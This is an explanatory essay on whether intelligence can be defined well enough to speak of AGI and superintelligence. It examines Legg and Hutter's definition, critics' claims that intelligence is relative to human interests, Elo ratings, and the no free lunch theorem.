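# Whether intelligence can be defined well enough to speak of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

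## What intelligence, AGI and superintelligence are taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can competently handle at least as wide a range of tasks as people can. Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly everything. Several companies say their goal is to build AGI, and much of the argument about the future of AI concerns whether superintelligence would follow and how soon. Both terms depend on the meaning of "intelligence", which psychologists and computer scientists have never agreed on.

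Some critics think that calling something intelligent only means that it is useful, by human standards, in a particular setting. On this view, "general" intelligence is either ill-defined or impossible. Other writers have responded with definitions meant to cover any system in any setting. The best known is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turn an informal definition of intelligence into a formula.

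### Agents, environments and goals

Most of the terms can be explained with a betting game that Legg and Hutter describe. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, a player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise, and then the game repeats.

The player is the *agent*, anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the coins and whoever tosses them and pays out. The guess is the action, and the way the coins land is the observation. The *goal* is to win as much money as possible. The *reward*, which economists would call *utility*, is a number that measures how well things have gone by that goal, here $1 or nothing each round.

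With two fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and no other strategy beats that. If each coin instead lands heads more than two thirds of the time, "two" is the better guess. A player who doesn't know about the bias has to discover it by keeping count, and then change strategy. This game already involves much of what people mean by intelligence, because the agent does not fully know its situation and has to learn from results what works.

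Legg and Hutter's scheme does not specify what goes on inside the agent, which could even be a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. The environment sets the goal, because it determines when rewards arrive. If wrong guesses about the same coins were rewarded, that would be a different environment. They chose this arrangement partly because nobody can explain a goal to a dog in words. A trainer uses treats instead, and many machines would need something similar.

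### Where the two terms come from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on the arms race, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, was warning about how self-replicating factories and advanced AI might affect the balance of power. He used the term for AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it could take a person's place at work.

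Hardly anyone adopted the phrase, and a few years later someone else came up with it independently. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for suggestions and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Legg, who had once worked for him. He liked its echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. But in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he said that the term lacked pizazz and was simply the best suggestion he got. So the name began as a book title, and nobody derived it from a theory of generality.

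The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its usual sense in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he applied it to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", with creative science, wisdom and social ability among his examples. People now mostly quote his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

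Bostrom does not consider an entity superintelligent just because it can do some things that no individual human can. He excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

AGI means AI that can do a wide range of tasks, usually at least as well as humans, while superintelligence means AI that has this breadth and also outperforms humans. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms, as in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website.

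### Seventy definitions and a summary

Definitions of intelligence differ widely. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, H. Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as the ability to solve hard problems. The psychologist E. G. Boring said that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.

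Legg and Hutter think the definitions on the list have more in common than they appear to. Three features recur: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combine these in a one-sentence definition, in which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

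Many definitions on the list instead name specific faculties, such as reasoning, planning or learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat those faculties as causes and intelligence as their effect, so a creature that got the same results by means people lack would count as equally intelligent. They are more critical of Terman's definition, which in their view only shifts the problem to defining "abstract thinking". They also question a 1921 definition of intelligence as knowledge, asking whether it would make a library intelligent.

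Most of that seems right, but the agreement among the 70 definitions is a little less impressive than it looks. *Universal Intelligence* reaches the same sentence from ten definitions that Legg and Hutter chose because they shared a perspective. The sentence also drops conditions that some people on the list cared about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil required the agent to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Howard Gardner, the psychologist behind "multiple intelligences", required it to solve problems that some culture values. Anyone who thinks either condition is essential will not accept the summary as neutral. Legg and Hutter doubt that any one definition is objectively correct.

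In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang, an AI researcher with a rival definition of his own, distinguishes a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes a use for some purpose. He judges working definitions by four standards borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. These standards conflict, and each researcher decides how to weigh them. Closeness to ordinary use alone makes opposing demands. A definition should be broad enough to include an average human being, or it describes something other than intelligence. It should also be one that something other than a human could meet, because otherwise it settles the question of machine intelligence in advance. Yet it should be narrow enough to exclude a program that sorts lists.

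Legg and Hutter's sentence is a simple working definition. Its weakness is that it is inexact about how wide "a wide range" is, and their formula is meant to fix this.

### Definitions and tests

Legg and Hutter resist the common demand that a definition of intelligence come with a way of measuring it, and they compare intelligence with randomness to explain why. The mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s as random when it has no significant regularity, or equivalently, when it can't be significantly compressed. This definition is exact, yet no test settles whether a given sequence meets it. Each statistical test detects only certain patterns, such as too many 1s, so a sequence can pass every available test while following a pattern that none of them detects. For example, the binary digits of pi pass the usual tests even though a short program can generate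 them.

If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing statistical tests, the digits of pi would count as random, and anyone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that met the definition. Legg and Hutter conclude that keeping the strong definition and improving the tests is better.

Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests measure is flawed because it would count a program as intelligent for passing IQ tests, even if the program could do little else. In 2003 P. Sanghi and D. L. Dowe described a computer program that could pass such tests. Legg and Hutter point out that a bundle of special routines for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might get a respectable score and be next to useless at anything else.

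The comparison with randomness shows that a definition can be good even though no test decides every case. Martin-Löf's definition of randomness is good because it captures what mathematicians already had in mind. Critics can still argue that achieving goals in many environments is not what anyone means by "intelligent", so the comparison does not settle whether that definition of intelligence is a good one.

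### Five complaints

Someone who says that intelligence cannot be defined may mean that the term is vague, that it is relative to something unstated, that it is self-contradictory, that nothing could satisfy it, or that nobody could measure it. These five claims need separate answers, and none implies another, except that if the term is self-contradictory, nothing could satisfy it.

A vague term has borderline cases, but it can still be coherent and apply clearly to other cases. No one can say exactly where chemistry stops and biology starts, but a horse is clearly a subject for biology. Wang notes that sciences like these acquired their boundaries gradually, without first being defined.

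IQ is an example of a relative term. A score reports where someone stands in a group, so "an IQ of 130" means little until one knows the group and the scale. Modern scores average 100, but Legg and Hutter give a standard deviation of 15 as common in the United States and 25 as common in Europe. A score of 130 is in roughly the top 2 percent on the American scale and the top 11 or 12 percent on the European one. Once the group and scale are stated, the score is no longer vague, and psychologists measure it every day. The objection that a term is relative can therefore be met by stating what it is relative to. Critics of "general intelligence" can reply that whatever one states will bring in human interests, which is a serious but separate argument.

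"The largest whole number" contradicts itself, since adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. The phrase is neither vague nor incomplete, and the only remedy is to give it up. Nothing could satisfy a term that contradicts itself.

An agent can be well defined even if it is impossible to build. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, allowing for every environment that a computer could simulate. Its definition is precise and consistent, and researchers have proved theorems about it, but no computer could run it because part of the calculation is uncomputable. Other agents can still fall short of AIXI by different amounts, so the impossibility of a perfect agent is no objection to calling one agent more intelligent than another.

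A quantity that nobody can measure in general may still be open to estimates. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In a given programming language, every finite string of digits has exactly one Kolmogorov complexity. It is small for a trillion zeros, since a few lines of code can print them. No program can compute it for every string, but compressing a string gives an upper bound.

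Complaints about the term "artificial general intelligence" tend to combine different objections. Goertzel, who made the term popular, finds fault with all three of its words. He objects to "general" because no real system will ever be totally general, which implies that nothing could satisfy the term. He answers this objection by adding that some systems are still more general than others. He also says that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means. This second objection is that the term is vague, and pointing to differences of degree doesn't answer it.

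### What a definition would have to do

A definition that is to support talk of AGI and superintelligence has three jobs.

A definition of intelligence has to make it possible to rank systems. Legg and Hutter quote the computer scientist W. L. Johnson, who in 1992 asked for a measure that would let researchers "judge one program more or less intelligent than another" and so tell whether they were making progress. The ranking doesn't need a threshold above which a system counts as intelligent, and it doesn't have to cover every pair. A ranking that put people above dogs and dogs above thermostats would still be useful if it left dogs and crows undecided.

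A definition of AGI has to say when a system counts as general. Hardly anyone would call IBM's chess computer Deep Blue general, though it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. But ranking systems by intelligence does not by itself show where generality begins. Someone has to decide which tasks matter and how well a system must do them. Gubrud based both on the work that people do. Goertzel goes further and treats generality as separate from degree of intelligence, which would allow one system to be broader than another but less able.

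A definition of intelligence that covers superintelligence also has to rank systems above the human range. IQ cannot do this because its scale is built from human scores. With a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive, so there is no one to calibrate the score against. Some machines may also outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the spread among them shifts as technology advances. For these reasons, Legg and Hutter want an absolute measure that runs from the simplest learning programs to agents far beyond any person. Defining AGI as "at least as good as a person at most tasks" sets a threshold for generality but does not rank the systems that pass it, even if one is far more capable than another.

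## The argument that intelligence is relative to an environment and to human interests

Critics of the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Combining the work of several of them gives three premises and two conclusions:

1. Nothing succeeds or fails except at some goal, in some environment.
2. When people call something intelligent, they count tasks that people value and compare the results with what people can do.
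3. No neutral rule settles which tasks to count or how much weight each should get.
4. So "general" intelligence can only mean intelligence like ours.
5. And there is no scale on which anything could be "far beyond" us.

The weak version of the argument holds that "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" have no clear meaning until someone supplies a list of tasks. The strong version holds that the terms describe something that could not exist.

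The writer Venkatesh Rao holds the weak version of this argument in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, where he doubts that AGI is a "well-posed concept" and adds that people are not general intelligences either. A computer that can run any program is general in a clean mathematical sense, but he thinks that sense does not carry over to intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, writing that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes and disputes that claim.

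Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a definition of AGI should be internally consistent and feasible. A definition that claims generality is consistent only if it really is general, and a definition is feasible if something could in principle meet it. They think that definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent and that definitions covering everything computable are infeasible.

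It is hard to argue that a single definition of AGI is both unclear and impossible to meet, because a critic who wants to show that nothing could be an AGI first has to say clearly what an AGI would be.

### Goals and environments

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Legg and Hutter build it into their scheme. In their coin game, for example, the best guess depends on the coins.

Chollet argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system, which includes a body, surroundings and a culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely in isolation, as if it were a "brain in jar". He considers human intelligence specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. He asks whether a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs, since the brain comes prepared for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. He also cites feral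 children, who grow up outside human culture and, he says, can no longer acquire language when they return to it.

MIRI, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, agrees that problem-solving always depends on an environment but denies that all specialists are equally narrow. Natural selection never prepared people for the Moon, yet astronauts could function there because learning from past experience works there as it does on Earth. An octopus cannot adapt to such a wide range of environments. People could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learned to drive cars and fly planes. Feral children show that a human brain needs other people while it develops, just as the visual cortex needs light. But evolution had no reason to build a brain that could do without something always present, so the example is weak evidence about how much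 of intelligence is stored in culture.

The best part of this reply is an example about predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a 73 percent chance. Another starts at 50 percent and adjusts as the results come in. If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the fixed rule is ideal, but the learning rule nearly matches it after a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, the fixed rule predicts very badly, while the learning rule soon does well. The success of both rules depends on the coin, but the learning rule is clearly more general, and we can see this without mentioning human beings.

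Chollet also pointed to the AI of the time, which was "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" such as playing Go. That description was fair in 2017 but no longer fits, because a single model can now write software, translate and answer legal questions.

If Max Planck, the physicist who started quantum theory, had been born among Stone Age hunter-gatherers, he might have become an unusually clever hunter or shaman. He could not have made the same discoveries, because he would have had neither the instruments nor the earlier physics. Some critics conclude that much of what we credit to intelligence is due to tools that people built up over centuries.

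The Planck example shows that achievements depend on the environment. It does not show that Planck would have been less intelligent in the Stone Age, because an ability concerns what someone would do in many situations, not just what they did in one. The example also compares two different agents, since a child raised by foragers would grow into a different adult from the Berlin professor, with different skills, such as getting food and clothing from a forest. Comparing the two men would require testing both in the same set of environments, and the result would depend on how many of those were forests and how many were laboratories. The example therefore supports the third premise more than the first.

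### Tasks that people value

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, defend the second premise most fully. They describe intelligence as a label people attach to a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive, including planning, communication and toolmaking. They compare it to a rainbow, which is real but exists only for an observer in the right position. In their view, a search for AGI "misses the point" because the label makes sense only in relation to people.

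They argue that we see intelligence when somebody gets a result we did not expect, and that we withdraw the label once we understand how it happened. California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies to disguise their scent, and people find this clever. When the same squirrel freezes in front of a car, people find it stupid. Yet freezing, like the scent disguise, is a fixed response that usually keeps squirrels alive, since their natural predators are sensitive to movement. People judge machines in a similar way. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, and chess lost much of its prestige as a sign of intelligence after computers mastered it.

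This seems to describe accurately how people use the word "intelligence", but it is less convincing as an account of what the word refers to. Chess programs did not get weaker when people stopped being impressed by them. If the everyday use of the label changes with our expectations, that is a reason to replace it with a working definition of the kind Wang describes, and Desmond and Haslam do not show that every such definition would change too.

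The argument is stronger when it concerns the standard used to judge intelligence. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes how researchers have compared animals with human infants and children, and have chosen tasks that suit human strengths. Such tests make it nearly certain that people will score highest, just as tests chosen to suit ducks would favor ducks.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only "with respect to human performance levels." He is not good compared with the best computers, and writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer especially difficult. He stands out among humans because people in general play badly and he plays much less badly.

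So "good at chess" usually implies a comparison with people, as "tall" does, and the second premise is right about that. Whether the choice of tasks is just as human-centered is a separate question, and two cases from biology support different answers.

Intelligence cannot mean success at just any goal, because bacteria far outdo humans at reproducing and nobody thinks bacteria are brilliant. Reproductive success is the obvious alternative standard if human interests are arbitrary. Biologists judge how well adapted a trait is by its fitness, which Philosophy Now's *The Astrobiological Cat* explains as the number of descendants that organisms with the trait produce. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes could have over 16 million descendants after eight hours. Critics will say that we leave reproduction out of intelligence because we don't come first at it.

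A better explanation is that a bacterium is extremely good at one thing and cannot take up another. For example, it would go hungry if it had to get its sugar by guessing coin flips. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success across many environments with different goals, so it gives bacteria a low score without referring to people. A critic can answer that taking up new goals happens to be what people are good at. That may well be why we came to care about this trait, but it is still real, and one could look for it in an octopus or a machine.

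Echolocation is a better example for the critics. Goldfeder and colleagues list it among the abilities that many animals have and people lack at a high level. A bat can catch a moth in the dark by listening to echoes, and most of us would call that a sense, not a sign of intelligence. But lists of the abilities that make humans general often include visual understanding, which also turns raw signals into a picture of the surroundings. It is hard to think of a reason to count visual understanding and not echolocation, other than that humans have it.

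The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the agent. A person is poor at echolocation unaided but good at it with a sonar set. The scheme of agents and environments can treat the sonar as part of either one, so someone has to decide where it belongs.

### Choosing and weighting the tasks

The third premise concerns choices like these, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) defend it in detail in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They classify intelligence as what philosophers call a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example, since to call someone healthy is to report on the state of their body and also to approve of it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that drawing the boundaries of such a concept, as any definition must, always involves a judgment about what is desirable.

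They then look for these judgments in definitions of AGI and human-level AI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which assumes that other work matters less. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, proposed a test in which a machine has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should go into an average American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, leaves out physical tasks but includes tasks that people value for reasons other than money.

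The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A trading program with no body might pass Suleyman's test but could never pass Wozniak's, while a household robot might do the reverse. Further experiments would not show which machine is more general, because the disagreement is about which task matters.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard this as a defect. They think people can legitimately disagree about what machines are worth building, and they object to treating this as a technical question for companies and engineers to settle. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further. They list "Presuming Value-Neutrality" among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, and they recommend that researchers pursue more specific goals, and several at once.

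This argument is persuasive as a criticism of existing definitions of AGI, but a survey of definitions cannot prove that no neutral rule exists. The main candidate is Legg and Hutter's formula, which counts every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The formula does not refer to human jobs or household tasks, but whether it is neutral depends on its mathematics.

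A concept with values built into it can still be useful for comparisons. Doctors can disagree about exactly what health includes and still agree that a marathon runner is healthier than a patient in intensive care.

### Whether "general" can only mean "like us"

Goldfeder and colleagues think that most talk of AGI treats a "general" system as one that resembles people, and that this is circular, because writers define generality by what humans can do and then hold humans up as the model of it. They argue that evolution made people highly specialized in whatever their survival required. Chess, which our ancestors never needed, feels harder to us than walking over rough ground, although it is easier for computers.

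Proponents of this argument say that human intelligence is specialized, and that we fail to notice because we can't perceive our blind spots. With limited memory, time and attention, people can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The mathematical form of this claim relies on the "no free lunch" theorem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk reject the conclusion that human brains are not general.

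Chess is probably the best evidence that people have blind spots when they judge ability by human standards. Someone who had only watched people play might reasonably have thought that world champions were close to perfect, until computers played much better. The best human performance in other activities may be just as far from perfect, but nothing yet performs well enough to show it.

That is a good argument against treating people as the limit of generality, but it does not show that "general" means "human-like". In one way it suggests the opposite, because saying that people have blind spots measures them against a wider range of tasks than they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues use such a range themselves, since the goal they would put in place of AGI includes filling gaps where people are incapable. They restrict that goal to important tasks, so human interests still affect the choice,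 but people can care about many tasks they cannot do. Biologists wanted to predict the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence long before anyone could do it reliably.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that no system with finite resources could be good at every computable task, and that calling a system "general" when it is good at only some tasks is a contradiction. They apply this argument to Chollet, who wrote after his 2017 essay that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

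But "general" rarely means "without exception". General practitioners and general stores cover a wider range than specialists without covering everything, and nobody finds their names contradictory. The contradiction appears only if "general" is taken in its most extreme sense. The charge of infeasibility against Legg and Hutter has a similar weakness, because their definition describes a quantity that agents can have more or less of and does not require any agent to do well in every environment.

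### A rating that is relative and exact

A measure can extend a long way past whatever it started from, so even if all our measures of intelligence start from people, something could still be measurably far beyond us. James Watt based the unit of horsepower on the work of horses, and engineers now use it for engines that no team of horses could match.

The Carlsen example points to the problem with this step, because saying that he is bad at chess compared with computers puts him and the computers on one scale. Chess players have such a scale, the Elo rating.

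An Elo rating is entirely relative. It is calculated from a player's wins, draws and losses against other rated players, and it applies only within that pool of players. Players gain points when they score more than the ratings predicted and lose points when they score less. The scale has no natural zero, and predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction.

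The differences, however, make exact predictions. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. For a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect half a point each. A player with a 200-point lead expects about 0.76 points per game. For a 750-point lead, 10^(−1.875) is about 0.0133, so the expected score is 1/1.0133, or about 0.987. Over 1,000 games the stronger player should score about 987 points, for example by winning 974 games and drawing 26. If the actual score were 800, anyone could see that the rating was wrong.

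Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has reached. A program 750 points above that would be rated 3632. In July 2015, Carlsen was 653 points above a player rated 2200, a level that usually goes with the title of Candidate Master. The program would therefore be further above the best human player than he was above a strong amateur, and we could establish this without settling what chess skill really is.

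The calculation does depend on a shared pool, in which the program plays people or plays weaker programs that have played people. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, gave the program Stockfish 18 a rating of 4103 at Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the starting position. That rating came from 808,907 games among 562 programs, with no people involved. Subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from it would be meaningless, because he earned his rating at ordinary chess in a different pool.

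Even so, the order of playing strength is not in doubt. Stockfish's developers state that it is stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. They also report that version 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on version 17, which predicts an average score of about 0.57 per game for the newer version. Both versions play better than any human, and the same kind of rating scale can still rank one above the other.

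For chess, then, the premises are true and the last conclusion is false. Success depends on the rules and the opponents, and people invented the game and decided that it mattered, but "far better than any human" still has a precise meaning.

### More than one game

Elo's method works for one game at a time, which leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. Comparing programs across even two games again requires deciding how much each game should count, which the ratings don't determine, although they are exact. Suppose program A is 200 points ahead of program B at chess, and B is 300 points ahead of A at Go. If the games count equally, B is better overall. If chess counts twice as much as Go, A is better, by 400 to 300.

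The weights make no difference when one system *dominates* another, meaning that it is ahead at everything. A program that beat its rival at both chess and Go would be better overall whatever weight each game had. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires greatly exceeding people in "virtually all domains of interest". A system that did so would be ahead under nearly any weighting, so people could agree that it was superintelligent without first agreeing on the weights. Someone still has to choose which domains are "of interest", so critics are right that the definition still depends on human interests.

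Some critics give another reason to doubt that intelligence can be measured at the top of the scale. People mostly agree about who is of roughly average intelligence, they say, but would never agree on a list of the most intelligent people alive. IQ tests similarly work tolerably well in the middle of the range, but breeding people purely for high scores might produce individuals who score 300 and cannot hold a conversation. A machine version of the test might show that a program with a score of 100 was intelligent without showing that one with a score of 500 was superhuman.

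The observation about disagreement is probably right, as one would expect when a word covers several loosely connected traits. Heavy people tend to be tall, for example, but the heaviest person in a country is rarely the tallest. The worry about tests is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Neither point shows that the top of the scale is meaningless, because differences between people's rankings would not matter if one candidate came first in all of them.

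Defenders of the term also compare intelligence with the speed of a vehicle. Speed is only a rough guide to how long a journey takes, since stops and loading also take time. But it would have been foolish to conclude from this, just before the first airliners, that crossing the Atlantic would not get any faster.

The online essay *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence* argues that "superintelligence" is not a coherent explanatory concept, because researchers who use the word are really describing minds of the same design with better resources and faster execution. This could be a correct account of how a machine would come to outperform people, but it is not a reason to deny that one could. Bostrom's definition concerns only performance, so a machine that exceeded people in almost every field through more memory and speed alone would meet it.

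### Whether concern about AI depends on the definition

People who worry about advanced AI often reply that their concern does not depend on a definition of intelligence. They care about what a system can do, especially in areas of economic or strategic importance. A machine no cleverer than a person could still change the world if it ran much faster, cost much less, or came in millions of copies that cooperated well. Some add that it is better to ignore everyday ideas of "true intelligence" because they shift each time computers succeed at something.

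Critics also say that nobody could confirm that a machine was superhuman without giving it real money, laboratories and time, because simulations are too crude and past data covers only problems people have already solved. Others reply that the difficulty of testing makes matters worse, since companies may well release such systems before testing them properly.

Other defenders supply the missing definition with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which they offer as a standard of intelligence that does not depend on human psychology. Critics object that a definition is useless if nobody can build what it describes. This is an objection to AIXI as a design but not as a standard, since some real agents can still come closer to it than others.

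The reply that concern about AI needs no definition of intelligence seems right. People could sensibly avoid poisons before they had a theory of chemistry, and a system that can break into power stations is dangerous whatever we call it. But some claims about AI do need a definition. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year cannot be right or wrong until someone says what would count as AGI. The idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves at an accelerating rate, also needs a definition if its supporters mean it literally. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, which argues against ranking all minds on one line, points out that an exponential growth curve must plot some quantity, and that intelligence cannot be that quantity without such a ranking.

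## Whether the no free lunch theorem rules out general intelligence

Critics who think general intelligence is impossible often cite the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods of searching or learning do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This seems to rule out a system that is better than others at every problem, since whatever it gained on some problems it would lose on others.

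### The theorem

Wolpert and Macready proved the best-known version of the theorem, which concerns search, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Suppose an engineer has a finite list of pump designs and can learn a design's running cost only by testing it. A problem is a function *f* that assigns each design one of a finite number of costs. With 10 designs and 5 possible costs, there are 5^10 such functions, or about 9.8 million. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next untested design based on the results so far.

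Let *d* be the list of costs that an algorithm finds in its first *m* tests. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any list *d*,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over every possible function *f* and count each one equally. Each term is the probability that the algorithm finds exactly those costs on that problem. If the algorithm uses no randomness, the term is either 1 or 0, so the sum is simply the number of problems on which it gets that result. All such algorithms therefore get any given result on exactly the same number of problems, and they tie on average however one scores the results.

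On average over all the functions, a method that moves toward cheaper designs therefore does exactly as well as one that moves toward more expensive designs or one that picks designs at random.

The theorem counts only the different designs that an algorithm tests, and ignores computing time. It also requires the numbers of designs and costs to be finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that if the designs vary continuously, the result fails except in a few extreme cases. This exception matters little in practice, because digital computers round numbers to finitely many digits. The most important assumption for the debate about AGI is that the average weights every function equally.

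### An example with three labels

Wolpert had already published a version of the theorem for learning. In that version, a learner sees the right answers for some cases and is scored only on how well it predicts the rest.

Suppose there are three points, each with a label of 0 or 1. That makes eight possible functions: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. If it sees 0 and 0, the function must be 000 or 001, so either guess is right for one function and wrong for the other. The same is true for the other three pairs. Any fixed rule for guessing is therefore right for exactly four of the eight functions, or half the time if all eight are equally likely.

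Now suppose that the two constant functions, 000 and 111, have probability 1/4 each, and the other six have probability 1/12 each. One rule predicts the third label by repeating the first two when they agree and guessing either label when they differ. The first two labels agree in 000, 001, 110 and 111, and the rule is right for 000 and 111, which have a total probability of 1/2. The labels differ in the other four functions, which have a total probability of 1/3, and there any guess is right half the time. The rule is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Guessing the opposite label when the first two agree would be right with probability only 1/3.

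The rule is the same in both cases. It beats guessing only when constant functions are common, so its success depends on how well it matches the world.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would say it returns 0 for 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the evidence, and exactly one in 19 of them does that. The rest are split evenly among the other 18 answers.

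Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the past success of simple patterns gives a learner no reason to expect more of them if every possible sequence of problems also counts equally. Even after seeing simple patterns continue in a thousand problems, the learner has no reason to expect one in the next. Anything that learns has to start with some preference among possible patterns, which researchers call an *inductive bias*, and the preference can't come entirely from experience.

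### Solving every possible problem

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), Julian Togelius, an AI researcher who wrote a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the theorem to the idea that an AGI could do everything. He says that if "everything" means solving every possible problem within a fixed time, the theorem makes it impossible. He adds that we don't know how to define the space of all possible problems, or whether it would have much to do with the problems people care about. He uses different arguments against narrower definitions of AGI. For example, he objects to defining AGI by economically important tasks because those tasks change whenever technology changes.

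Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against any definition that claims "true generality", including Legg and Hutter's. LeCun, one of Goldfeder's coauthors, makes the same argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, saying there "can never be a completely general intelligence". But he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans "in all domains". He objects to the word "general" and prefers the term "artificial super intelligence".

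No system could learn every possible function well from limited evidence. But AGI usually means matching the range of things people can do, and people don't learn every possible function either.

The theorem also doesn't favor specialists over generalists. Averaged over all possible functions, both do no better than random guessing. If the problems we met were a uniform sample of all possible ones, we could infer nothing about new cases from past ones, and no dog could learn to come when called. Dogs do learn this, so the problems they face cannot be such a sample. To draw a conclusion about AGI from the theorem, a critic would need to show that real problems are so unlike one another that no single system could be good at most of them.

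### The problems that people actually face

Wolpert and Macready did not think that real problems were uniform. They wrote in 1997 that the problems facing a practitioner certainly "will not have a flat prior", meaning that some are more likely than others. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform average as a mathematical tool and says that nobody should read the theorems as advocating it. What they bring out, in his view, is that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. For any particular score,

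P(score) = Σ P(*f*) × P(score | *f*, algorithm),

where P(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*. Nothing in P(*f*) depends on the algorithm, and nothing in the other factor depends on the world. An algorithm does well if it gets good scores on the problems that are likely to come up.

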